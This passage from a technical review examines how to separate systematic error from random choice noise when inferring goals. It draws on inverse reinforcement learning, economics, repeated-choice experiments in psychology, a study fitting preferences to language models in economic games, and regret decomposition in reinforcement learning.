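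A better solution, where the data allow it, is to tie utility to something with a known unit. Suppose B has a delay of known length on some days, and a delay of 5 minutes makes the commuter equally likely to take A or B. One unit of utility is then worth 5 minutes, the precision is 0.2 per minute, and the loss from noise is about 2.1 minutes a day. This assumes the commuter gives a minute of delay its proper weight. Someone who gives delays too little weight would appear to have strong preferences between routes.

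Analysts can also assume a temperature, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) do for the main results of *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A wrong assumption does no harm if the analyst only wants to rank the routes, but it matters when the fitted utilities must be compared with a quantity measured in other units. If the analyst assumes a precision of 0.4 per minute when the true figure is 0.2, B's lead over A will appear to be worth 2.5 minutes instead of 5. When roadworks add 4 minutes to B, the analyst will recommend A, although B is still better by a minute. Villin and colleagues report that their guarantees still hold under a wrong temperature, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

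### A steady mistake looks like a preference

Under the softmax formula, the most frequent choice in a situation is always the one with the highest utility. An analyst who is free to give each action any utility will therefore find no systematic error in any policy. The reminder system from the earlier worked example sends B 70.5% of the time, although A produces more completed lessons. From the record alone, the analyst would conclude that the system's objective ranks B first. They would then estimate the systematic error as zero, when it is 2.0 lessons per hundred learners. They would also estimate a positive noise cost, because they would count each departure from B as a loss, even though the noise increased completed lessons.

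Rawat and Rust give an extreme version of the same problem. An analyst can define the reward as the logarithm of each action's observed probability. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly and makes that behaviour optimal, but it does not explain why the decision-maker acted that way.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out such tricks. They describe a decision-maker by two parts, a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the biases and errors. The analyst sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and wants to recover both parts. Their first result, which has a one-line proof, is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because one can always define a planner that produces the policy from that reward function. The table lists three explanations that fit every policy.

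| Reward function | Planner | Loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 |
| 1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for the others | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 |
| −1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for the others | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 1 |

According to the first two, the decision-maker never makes a mistake, and according to the third it never does anything else.

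The main result concerns simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function reproduces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code can turn a description of the policy into any of the three explanations in the table, so these empty explanations are among the simplest that exist.

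The behaviour of a commuter who wants a short journey and plans somewhat badly also fits a commuter who wants a long journey and is very bad at getting one. Describing the second commuter takes little more than adding two minus signs to the description of the first, one for the reward function and one for the planner, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably much more complex than the empty ones. A full account of a person's biases has to include their sizes. In one well-known experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to settle disputed questions, such as whether a common pattern of choices between gambles is irrational.

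One weakness of the argument is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Their result applies to languages in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign or picking the largest number in a list, have short programs. This includes the languages people use. Someone designing a language to favour the right explanation would already need to know that explanation.

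People work out each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this objection by arguing that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. This seems right, but people can sometimes state them directly. The owners of a reminder system, for example, can say that they want completed lessons. The problem is most serious when nobody can state the objective, or when the auditor suspects that the system is pursuing a different one.

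### Adding data and assumptions

More varied data can remove some of the ambiguity. In sequential decisions, adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving doesn't change the best policy. Rewards that differ only in such bonuses therefore fit the original behaviour equally well, but they can lead to different behaviour after the environment changes, because an action may then lead to a different state and the bonus no longer cancels. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same decision-maker in two sufficiently different environments identifies the rewards up to a constant.

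Villin and colleagues choose the environments deliberately. They first cycle through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then ask the expert for demonstrations where these would be most informative. In their experiments, this method learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But all of this assumes that the expert is optimal apart from softmax noise. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when the expert may be irrational, even observing it in many environments need not resolve the ambiguity. The same systematic error can recur in each environment, as when a commuter misjudges distances in every city.

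Another approach assumes a particular kind of mistake. Owain Evans and colleagues did this in 2015 for people who plan only a short way ahead or give too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred the size of these biases together with the preferences. The method can find only the biases the analyst included. Later work starts from a planner that is rational apart from noise and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. This requires fewer specific guesses but still assumes that people are not too far from rational.

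Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use the fact that people tend to repeat their choices. They imagine someone with three routes to work who takes the longer route A four days in a row, although B is the shortest. The softmax model, which they call Boltzmann rationality, still predicts B on the fifth day. If the analyst already knows that the person wants a short journey, the model treats each day's choice as independent, so the first four choices don't change its prediction.

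Their alternative applies the softmax to whole policies instead of single choices or sequences:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but each person has one policy and sticks to it. The analyst starts with these probabilities and updates them with each observed choice.

For example, suppose every commuter has a usual route, takes it 90% of the time and otherwise takes one of the other two at random. The routes have values of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C, and the precision is 1. Before any choices are observed, the formula gives a 28% chance that a commuter takes A on a given day. After the commuter takes A once, the chance of taking it the next day is 79%, and after four days on A it is almost 90%. The ordinary softmax model gives 24% every day.

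In realistic problems there are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to generate them. They tested the method on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, ordinary softmax predictions were no more accurate than random guesses. Although the policy distribution used data only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes, it did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people playing. An assistant trained with the policy distribution also worked better with a simulated human partner than one trained with the softmax model. Surprisingly, giving the assistant a memory of its partner's earlier moves made little difference, perhaps because such assistants are harder to train.

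This is good evidence that much of what softmax models treat as noise is habit, but it doesn't settle whether the habit is a mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan knew the objective, because everyone in the game is trying to deliver soup. If they had not known it, they might not have been able to tell whether a player who always walked the long way round the counter was making a systematic error or liked the walk. They also assume that people are close to optimal most of the time.

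*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller change to the softmax model by letting precision vary between situations. The model can then describe someone who chooses carefully on quiet roads and carelessly in heavy traffic. As long as precision is positive, however, the best action remains the most likely one in every situation, so the model still cannot describe a person who usually gets a particular situation wrong.

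### Inconsistency and misspecification in economics

Economists have their own way of dividing up the choices that a fitted utility function fails to explain. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2013), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, start from the idea that a choice reveals a ranking. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the shopper apparently prefers the first. A utility function also ranks the baskets, and the measure of misfit is the extent to which the two rankings conflict. They prove that this misfit has two parts:

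misfit of the chosen family of functions = inconsistency + misspecification

Inconsistency is the conflict that would remain under the best utility function of any kind, because the choices contradict one another. If a shopper picks X over Y on Monday and Y over X on Tuesday, no single ranking can fit both choices. Misspecification is the extra conflict that arises because the analyst considered only functions of a certain form. A simple way to measure conflict is to count the choices a ranking fails to explain. Suppose the best possible ranking explains 46 of 50 choices and the best ranking within the analyst's family explains 41. The analyst's ranking leaves nine choices unexplained, four due to inconsistency and five to misspecification.

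Halevy and colleagues applied their ranking-based method to an existing set of experimental choices between risky options. They found that departures from expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, were more frequent and more pronounced than earlier work had suggested. Researchers usually fit such data by minimising the distance between predicted and observed choices, as Halevy and Zrill (2016) explain in *Parametric Recovery Methods*. In an experiment reported in the published version of their paper, Halevy and colleagues (2018) found that the ranking-based method predicted choices significantly better than this approach. It is less clear how much misspecification matters for prediction. In *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction*, Zrill (2024) compared a popular simple model of choice under risk with predictions that assume no particular formula,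 and found that the simple model was almost as accurate.

Misspecification is a fault in the analyst's model, which is different from systematic error in a person's choices. Someone who always buys the wrong insurance makes perfectly consistent choices, and some utility function will fit them. Both parts of the misfit can then be zero, even if the person loses a lot of money.

Inconsistency is closer to choice noise, but it can have other causes. Contradictory choices may be errors in pursuing one preference, or they may come from deliberately pursuing several, as when a whole family shares one account. To distinguish these cases, Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, looks for a small set of preferences that leaves few choices unexplained. This method again relies on an assumption of simplicity, but a much narrower one than Armstrong and Mindermann considered,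 because it assumes that people mostly choose what they prefer.

### A joint fit to the choices of language models

The most detailed recent attempt to estimate goals and flaws together concerns language models. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games against a scripted partner and fitted what they call the Preference-Behavior Model to the choices. Its utility function is:

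U = (1/10) · {θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE}

X is the player's own money, Y is the partner's money and E is an environmental score. The weight θₘ measures how much money matters, and θₐ is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money, from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for a selfless one. θₑ is positive if the player dislikes inequality and negative if the player seeks it. θᵥ is the weight on the environment.

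To deal with the scale problem, the researchers require θₘ, |θₑ|, and θᵥ to sum to 1 and measure money in units of ten tokens, the amount each player receives per round. This gives the fitted precision a definite value, but that value doesn't measure noise alone. A player who puts little weight on money needs a higher precision to choose between two payoffs as consistently as a player who cares only about money.

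Five further parameters describe how the player turns these preferences into choices.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely choices follow the calculated values of the actions |
| Discount factor | How much weight later rounds receive |
| Planning weight | The chance that a decision takes only the current round into account |
| Repetition bias | A tendency to repeat the previous action, or to avoid it |
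| Lapse rate | The chance of an even random draw from all the actions |

The discount factor and the repetition bias produce departures that would remain without the randomness, so they count as systematic error. Lapses are choice noise. The planning weight involves both, since a player who ignores the future on a random half of its decisions is short-sighted and noisy.

Each game lasts one to five rounds, and in each round the player chooses a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number is a contribution, and each token contributed returns less than one token to the giver but more than one token to the two players combined. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of their money if their joint contributions fall short of a threshold. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that regrows but can collapse. The model's prompt contains the rules and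 a description of how the partner will behave.

Suppose a token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. Giving it costs the giver a net 0.4, so a player who cares only about its own and its partner's money gains from giving when θₐ is above one third. By varying the returns, the researchers can narrow down θₐ. But a refusal to give could also mean that the player failed to foresee that the partner would copy its generosity in the next round. Single-round games rule out this explanation, which is one reason to vary the number of rounds.

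The researchers created 500 scenarios for each game. Each of three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) played 100 of them ten times and the other 400 once. The models played under 24 personas, which are instructions to care about certain outcomes, and in a control condition without one. One persona had no priorities, so only 23 had a definite target for the fitted weights. The models also completed fifteen preference tests, mostly from experiments on people, in which they divided money or chose between money and an environmental cause.

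Without a persona, the models appeared to value the partner's money about as much as their own in the tests but to give it almost no weight in the games. Poor planning cannot explain the whole difference, because the difference persisted in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

With personas, the fitted weights broadly followed the instructions. The correlation between intended and fitted weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests. The method was better at detecting extreme priorities than moderate ones. In the games, personas with intended money weights of one third and one half had almost the same average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. A persona that cared only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game.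 The instruction may have had less influence there, or the models may not have worked out how to protect the resource. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps may also come from games that do not distinguish the weights well or from a poor choice of formulas.

To test the fits, they predicted choices in held-out scenarios. The joint model predicted better than a model of a player who pursued the persona's intended goals perfectly. It also predicted better, on every measure in every game, than a model that kept the intended goals and refitted all five behavioural parameters. Fitting the preferences but assuming almost perfect decisions also gave worse predictions. So both sets of parameters help predict behaviour, but this doesn't show that each flaw has ended up in the right set.

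The researchers then used the parameters fitted in one game, without adjustment, to predict choices in another, and again compared the results with a perfect player who had the intended goals. The transferred model predicted the actual choice more often than the perfect player in most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk game. It did slightly worse for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool game and for Muse in the transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game. It always assigned the observed choices a higher probability, but this is a weak test because the perfect player assigns almost no probability to anything except its preferred action. Predictions of the resulting payoffs and environmental scores were mixed. The collective-risk game was the best source for predicting the other two, possibly because it has features of both.

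Transfer is useful evidence that a reward function does more than list what a model did in one game, because such a list would be of no use in another game with different rules. But transfer does not rule out a flaw that the model carries from game to game, and Abels and colleagues say that joint estimation does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making.

A low fitted precision can mean either that the player misjudged the actions or that it judged them correctly and then chose partly at random. For example, two players might each face ten scenarios, ten times each, with one action better than the other by the same amount in every scenario. The first player misjudges three of the scenarios and picks the worse action in all ten runs of each. The second judges every scenario correctly but picks the worse action in three of its ten runs. Both make 30 bad choices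 out of 100. The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices without regard to how they cluster, so a model with only a precision parameter fits both players equally well and gives them the same precision. Removing the randomness would correct all 30 of the second player's bad choices and none of the first's. An analyst who knows which action is better can tell the players apart only by comparing repeated runs of the same scenario.

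## Repeated-choice experiments on people, 2016 to 2026

Psychologists developed ways to learn from repeated cases decades ago, mostly while studying eyesight. In the double-pass method, a participant might look for a faint letter in a series of grainy images, then go through the same images again in a different order. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies this method to telling words from non-words and traces it to work by Burgess and Colborne, Ahumada, and Neri. The method measures the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of cases on which the participant gave the same answer both times.

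### Agreement between two answers

When a case has two possible answers and a person gives one of them with probability p, two independent attempts match with probability:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Someone who picks between two answers with equal probability has p = 0.5 and repeats the same answer half the time. Agreement rises to 68% when p is 0.8 and 90.5% when p is 0.95. A steady bias moves p towards 0 or 1, which raises agreement, while random noise moves p towards 0.5, which lowers it. The formula doesn't account for which answer is correct, so a person who is reliably wrong has the same agreement as one who is just as reliably right.

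That is why researchers also record accuracy. Suppose a clerk gets 80% of yes-or-no decisions right. If the chance of a right decision is 80% on every file, agreement will be 68%. If the clerk always gets the same 20% of files wrong, agreement will be 100%. An agreement of 84% means that the clerk changes the decision on 16% of the files. By the pass/fail formula given earlier, half of that 16%, or 8 points of the 20% error rate, is variance, and the remaining 12 points are squared bias.

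Habits unrelated to the case also raise agreement between repeated choices. A listener who picks the first of two sounds 90% of the time, without attending to either, will make the same choice both times on 82% of the pairs. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* therefore estimates the noise and the preference for one position together. The usual model, set out in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, splits the evidence in a person's head into a part that depends only on the stimulus and a random part that changes every time. It expresses internal noise as the standard deviation of the random part divided by that of the stimulus-driven part.

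### Not noisy, just wrong

Most studies of decision-making never repeated a case. Analysts fitted a model of good behaviour and called whatever it failed to explain noise. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) objected in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that much of this apparent noise may come from a fixed but faulty calculation missing from the model.

Their first example is a politician who hires two polling companies. One company interviews 900 people a week and the other 100. The best estimate of the politician's approval rating gives the larger poll a weight of 0.9, but the politician doesn't know the sample sizes and takes a plain average. If true approval stays at 60%, the week-to-week standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points for the best estimate and about 2.6 for the plain average. The politician's rule contains no randomness, since the same two poll results always produce the same estimate,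 but the extra variation looks like noise to anyone who knows only that approval has not changed.

A double-pass test would correctly classify the politician's mistake as systematic, but it would fail on their second example, a simulated detector that judges which way a striped pattern leans. Each image carries a little random noise, which stands for noise in the eye. A detector tuned to stripes of the wrong width produced outputs with a standard deviation 54 times that of a well-tuned detector, so the wrong tuning accounted for more than 98% of the variability. If an experimenter showed the same pattern twice, the noise in the eye would differ and the answer might too. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, a 2026 study, states the usual reasoning that a change of answer to an identical stimulus must come from internal noise. The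 detector's answers do change because of internal noise, but retuning it would remove nearly all the variation without reducing the noise in the eye.

Beck and colleagues expect such faults to be common because exact calculation is rarely possible. For example, the time needed to work out exactly which odours are present in a mixture grows exponentially with the number of odours that matter. Brains must therefore approximate, and their approximations are cruder in harder tasks. In a simulated network that combined sight and sound, adding neurons averaged away their own noise but did not reduce the loss from giving the less reliable sense too much weight.

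### Two to sixteen cards

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a task that could test this view. Participants saw 2 to 16 cards, about three a second, each with a striped pattern at some angle. They then said which of two or three decks the cards came from. The angles in each deck clustered loosely around a different average, so one card was weak evidence and a good answer required adding up many of them. The best method adds the following amount to a deck's score for every card:

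κ cos(2(θ − μ))

Here θ is the angle of the card, μ is the average angle of the deck and κ measures how tightly the deck clusters around that average. In the two-deck version, the averages were 45° to either side of vertical and κ was 0.5. A card at +45° adds 0.5 to one deck's score and subtracts 0.5 from the other's, which multiplies the odds in favor of the first deck by about 2.7. A vertical card changes neither score.

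People did worse than this method, and the researchers considered three places where noise might enter.

| Source | What the noise disturbs | Effect of a longer sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | The perceived angle of each card, and through it the scores of all decks at once | Noise grows |
| Inference | The score of each deck separately, as the person interprets and adds up the cards | Noise grows |
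| Selection | The final scores, once, when the person chooses | Noise stays the same |

The variability of people's choices grew almost linearly with the number of cards, which rules out selection as the main source. Sensory noise could produce such growth only if participants could barely distinguish angles 19° apart in the two-deck version and 23° apart in the three-deck version, although the cards looked alike in both. A second experiment directly measured participants' threshold for telling angles apart. On half the trials, a tone signalled them to judge only the last card, and their threshold was 2.4°. When the researchers fitted all three sources together, inference accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

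*Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* also provides evidence against noise in selection. It tested the idea that people choose at random in proportion to their beliefs, like a softmax policy at a fixed temperature. Under that rule, the internal noise ratio in a double-pass test should fall from 1.89 when the task is so hard that people get 58% right to 0.93 when they get 75% right. But the ratio stayed roughly constant for all three participants.

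Noise in inference could still be Beck's faulty calculation under another name, because a person who always misreads certain angles would also accumulate more error with every card. Drugowitsch and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment in which every sequence came up twice, far enough apart that no participant reported noticing. They modelled the evidence a person draws from a card as:

evidence = correct evidence + f(θ) + ε

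The function f can be any steady distortion and has the same value on both occasions, while ε is random and changes. If the two have variances σ_b² and σ_v², then the systematic share of the error is:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_v²)

This is also the correlation between a person's errors on the two occasions, so the researchers could estimate it without knowing f. When a sequence favours neither deck, the chance of giving the same answer twice is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% if all the error is random, 61% if a third is systematic and 100% if all of it is. When the cards clearly favour one deck, people tend to give the same answer twice whatever kind of error they make, so the researchers accounted for the strength of the evidence in each pair when they fitted ρ to the choices in all the pairs.

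Systematic error accounted for 33% of the loss with two decks and 37% with three. The rest was random, and in the two-deck version this random part wasted 29% of the information in every card.

The experiment also identified some of the systematic biases. Participants saw each sequence again with the cards in a different order, with the angles mirrored around the deck's average, or with both changes. These changes make no difference to the best method, but people agreed with their earlier answers less often. They gave too much weight to the latest cards and to cards close to vertical or horizontal. These habits explained 72% of the systematic part with two decks and 46% with three. The rest came from biases that the researchers could measure but not identify. Being able to measure such biases is an advantage over the approaches in the previous section that find only the biases an analyst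 has thought of.

The systematic share was much the same in the first and second halves of the experiment, and for pairs close together and far apart, which suggests that drifting biases do not explain the result. If a participant had favoured late cards in the first half hour and early cards in the second, the two answers would have differed and the analysis would have counted a steady habit as noise. Beck's detector does not easily explain the result either, because with a threshold of 2.4° there was little sensory noise for a wrong calculation to amplify. A wrong calculation could still have amplified noise that arose within the calculation itself.

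The two-thirds figure is a share of the variance in people's internal evidence, not of their wrong answers or of the regret defined earlier. Lowering a temperature would not remove this kind of choice noise. The participants already behaved much like greedy policies, nearly always choosing the deck with the highest score at that moment, but the scores fluctuated. Combining several answers to the same sequence would help, as a majority vote does for a program that usually gets a case right.

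The systematic and random parts may also depend on each other. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that favouring recent cards makes sense for someone whose running total gets noisier with every step, because the latest card has picked up the least noise. If so, part of the bias is a sensible response to the noise and would be a mistake only if the noise went away.

### Consistency as a general measure

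In *Leveraging decision consistency to decompose suboptimality in terms of its ultimate predictability*, Wyart (2019) proposed using consistency much more widely. Researchers rarely measure it, but they can use it to divide people's departures from any model of decision-making into a part that a better model could predict and a part that no model could.

Vision researchers had already worked out what this implies for the best possible model. If a person repeats the same answer with frequency a in a two-option task, *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* puts the highest achievable rate of correct predictions between a and:

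(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The upper limit comes from solving the agreement formula for p. With 68% agreement, the limits are 68% and 80%. The upper limit applies to a person who gives the more common answer 80% of the time on every case, because a model that always predicts that answer is right 80% of the time. The lower limit applies to a person who is perfectly consistent on 36% of cases and tosses a coin on the other 64%, where the model is right only half the time. An analyst whose model already predicts 78% of the choices can therefore improve it by at most two percentage points, although 22% of its predictions fail.

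The weakness of the proposal is that people change between the first answer and the second. Someone who remembers a case may repeat the earlier answer, which makes the behaviour look more systematic than it is. Someone who has improved through learning will give a different answer for a good reason, which makes the behaviour look less systematic than it is. The preceding trial can also affect the answer. In the card task, participants slightly favoured whichever deck had just been correct, and the researchers had to allow for this separately.

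Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, review studies in which people chose twice between the same two gambles. When the gambles had similar expected values, people reversed their choice about 25% of the time. Part of this came from a gradual shift towards safer gambles during the experiment, but more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent in an analysis that allowed for the shift. Slips of the finger can't explain all the reversals, because slips would affect easy and hard choices equally, and only about 2% to 5% of choices were inconsistent when one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect.

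### When nobody compares repeats

The balance between perception and calculation depends heavily on the task. In *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, Stengård and van den Berg (2019) asked thirty people whether a group of four tilted ellipses contained a target. Targets tended to lean clockwise and the other ellipses counterclockwise. Some displays lasted 67 milliseconds, and others stayed on screen until the participant answered.

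The researchers compared each person with two ideal observers, one with the same sensory noise as the person and one with none. A person who reaches 80% of the first observer's sensitivity and 70% of the second's has lost 30 percentage points, 20 from imperfect computation and 10 from sensory noise. On this measure, computation caused 92.6% of the loss with unlimited time but only 27.0% with brief displays. People fell short of the first observer by a similar amount in both conditions, 16.6% with unlimited time and 19.2% with brief displays. Computation's share shrank because the brief displays added a large sensory loss.

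Sanborn and colleagues say this experiment extends the result of the card task to visual search. It supports the claim that people lose accuracy in the calculation as well as in the senses, but not the two-thirds figure, because Stengård and van den Berg did not compare answers to repeated displays. Their "imperfect computation" includes systematic error as well as noise. They simulated several faults, including random errors in weighing each ellipse and a fixed false belief about how much the angles vary, and found that all of them produced errors in the final evidence with roughly the same bell-shaped pattern.

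Without repeated samples, what researchers call variance may include consistent behaviour. In *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022) showed people coloured balls from one of two jars and asked which jar they came from. In one version, 20% of the balls in one jar were of the rare colour, compared with 10% in the other. One rare ball in a sample of ten is stronger evidence for the 10% jar than no rare balls in a sample of two. Someone who picks the 20% jar whenever a rare ball appears will always pick the 20% jar in the first case and the 10% jar in the second, even though the first is stronger evidence for the 10% jar. The researchers fitted a smooth curve relating choices to the strength of the evidence and defined variance as the average gap between the curve and the choices. No such curve can follow this person's rule, so a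 consistent habit adds to the variance, as the researchers recognise. They found that people who used simple rules like this had more variance and less bias than people who weighed the evidence in a roughly Bayesian way but with the wrong weights. Repeating the same samples would have shown how much of that variance was random.

### Random exploration

In most of these tasks, randomness could only lower a person's score. When people can learn from the results, randomness may also help them explore. Earlier experiments found that people choose less predictably when they have more choices ahead of them, as if they were adding randomness to learn. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, asked whether this behaviour is random. A choice that looks random may instead be a response to something the observer missed,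 as when a diner skips a favourite restaurant to avoid someone inside.

Participants played a series of games with two slot machines, one of which paid more on average. The experimenters dictated the first four plays of each game, which fixed what the player knew, and then allowed either one free choice or six. Several minutes later, without warning, the same game came up again with the same four plays and payouts. The analysis used only the first free choice in each game and covered 65 people, who averaged about 65 repeated pairs each.

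If players choose the machine with the lower average so far purely at random, with probability p, their two choices should differ in 2p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is one minus the agreement formula. If the payouts they have seen fully determine their choice, the two choices should never differ. The actual rate of disagreement fell between these predictions, whether players had one free choice or six. It was higher with six, so at least some of the extra variability was not a fixed response to the payouts.

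To measure the two parts, Wang and Wilson modelled the difference in appeal between the machines as:

ΔQ = ΔR + A·ΔI + b + n_det + n_ran

ΔR is the difference in average payout so far, A·ΔI is a bonus for the machine the player knows less about, and b is a preference for the left or right side. The term n_det stands for any other steady response to what the player has seen. It is the same both times, while n_ran changes. n_det accounted for 14% of the combined variance of the two noise terms (95% interval 5% to 29%), so randomness accounted for up to 86%.

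The 14% is not directly comparable with the 33% and 37% from the card task. This model has separate terms for the information bonus and the side preference, so the 14% excludes them, whereas the card-task figures include every steady distortion of the evidence. The 14% is probably also too low, because the method underestimated the standard deviation of the steady term by about 32% in tests on simulated players. A simple proportional correction would raise the share to roughly a quarter. The 86% is an upper limit on randomness because it includes the effects of anything that differed between the two games, such as where the player was looking or what they remembered from earlier games.

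Randomness only hurts a player who has one free choice, but a player with six may learn enough from it to make up for the loss. Both noise terms grew by about the same proportion in the six-choice games. Wang and Wilson suggest that the players may have attended less to the payouts instead of adding noise. Showing people the same choice twice cannot distinguish between these explanations, because of the problem of scale described in the previous section.

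## The cost of randomness in reinforcement learning theory, 2020 to 2026

Psychologists have to infer values and noise from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning theorists usually take the value of every action as given and calculate how much a certain amount of randomness reduces reward. Their results also cover sequences of decisions, where separating systematic error from the loss due to noise takes more care because each choice affects which situations come next.

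### Splitting regret state by state

Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s (the field's word for a situation) and making the best possible choices from then on. Suppose the learned policy makes the first k decisions in a sequence and the best policy makes the rest. When k is zero, the result is the best achievable value. When k covers the whole sequence, it is the value of the learned policy. Raising k by one hands the learned policy a single extra decision. Everything before that decision stays the same, and the best policy still makes all the later choices, so the value falls by the gap between the best action and the learned policy's average choice in that state. Adding up these falls gives the regret:

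regret = E Σₜ [max Q(sₜ, a) − Σ π(a|sₜ) Q(sₜ, a)]

where E averages over the states that the learned policy visits. This is the performance difference lemma. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states it in this form and credits Howard (1960) and Kakade and Langford (2002). If g(s) is the action that the learned policy rates highest in state s, each bracket splits in two:

[max Q(s, a) − Q(s, g(s))] + [Q(s, g(s)) − Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a)]

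The left part is systematic error and the right part is noise cost. With one decision, this is the identity from the start of the report, but with several, it can differ from the result when an operator switches off the noise and reruns the system.

For example, a delivery robot chooses between a main corridor, worth 10, and a side corridor. It ranks the main corridor first but, because of noise, enters the side corridor 20% of the time. There it should turn back, which would be worth 8, but it always carries on, which is worth 3. The policy is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, so regret is 1.4. The state-by-state split assigns 0.4 to noise at the entrance, because entering the side corridor would lose 2 on 20% of trips even if the robot acted optimally afterwards. The remaining 1.0 is systematic error in the side corridor, where carrying on loses another 5 on those trips. But the greedy version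 of the policy never enters the side corridor, so if the split is based on a rerun without noise, systematic error is 0 and the full 1.4 is counted as noise.

Noise can also help far more than the state-by-state split suggests. Suppose the robot has to pull a door open, but its scores favour pushing, so it pushes 80% of the time and pulls 20% of the time. Each attempt takes a minute. It needs five attempts on average instead of one, so regret is four minutes. A push would waste only one minute if the best policy took over afterwards, so the state-by-state split gives a systematic error of one minute per attempt, or five in total, and a noise cost of −1. But the greedy version pushes forever. If the operator stops it after 100 minutes, the rerun shows a systematic error of 99 minutes and a noise cost of −95.

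An operator considering switching off the noise needs the rerun. The state-by-state split is better for finding states where the ranking is wrong, and an auditor can calculate it from existing records, given good estimates of Q. Those estimates are often hard to get, because Q assumes perfect play afterwards and few auditors know what perfect play looks like.

The lemma also works with the two policies' roles exchanged, as in the lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma*. The states are then those the best policy visits, and the action values assume that the learned policy makes the later choices. The best policy never leaves the main corridor, and entering the side corridor is worth only 3 to a robot that will continue down it, so this version attributes the whole 1.4 to noise. An analyst who reports a state-by-state split has to say which version the split uses.

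Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the same loss in each state, the best action's value minus the chosen action's value, and add it up over the states that a policy visits after deployment. They describe this as a local view of rationality, which judges each move separately. But since Q includes the rewards that follow a move, the lemma implies that their total equals the ordinary long-run regret, provided the policies considered include the best one. They divide the gap between this loss in training and in deployment into a part due to changes in the environment and a part due to limited training experience, but they do not separate wrong rankings from noise. A change in the environment can produce systematic error in a policy that ranked every action correctly during training.

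Both versions of the split measure error against a perfect, noiseless policy, which can be unfair to a system that cannot remove its noise. The usual example is a path along the edge of a cliff. The edge is the shortest route for a walker who never slips, but a walker who sometimes steps sideways should stay further away. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) used this problem in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* to test a learning method that accounts for the losses caused by its own exploration. The state-by-state split counts the safer route as a systematic error, even if it is the best route for a walker who cannot stop slipping.

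### The cost of temperature when the scores are correct

Suppose a softmax policy uses the true action values v(a) as its scores. Its choice probabilities maximise the average value plus T times the entropy, where entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a). Entropy is zero for a certain choice and log n for an even draw among n actions. Always taking the best action gives a total of v*, the best action's value, with no entropy. The softmax policy's total must be at least as high, so:

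v* − Σ π(a) v(a) ≤ T × entropy ≤ T log n

This bound holds however close the actions are in value. When their values differ clearly, the value lost to randomness can be much lower than the bound. For two actions whose values differ by 1, the loss is 1/(1 + exp(1/T)).

| Temperature | Cost of randomness | Bound, T log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.347 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.139 |
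| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.069 |

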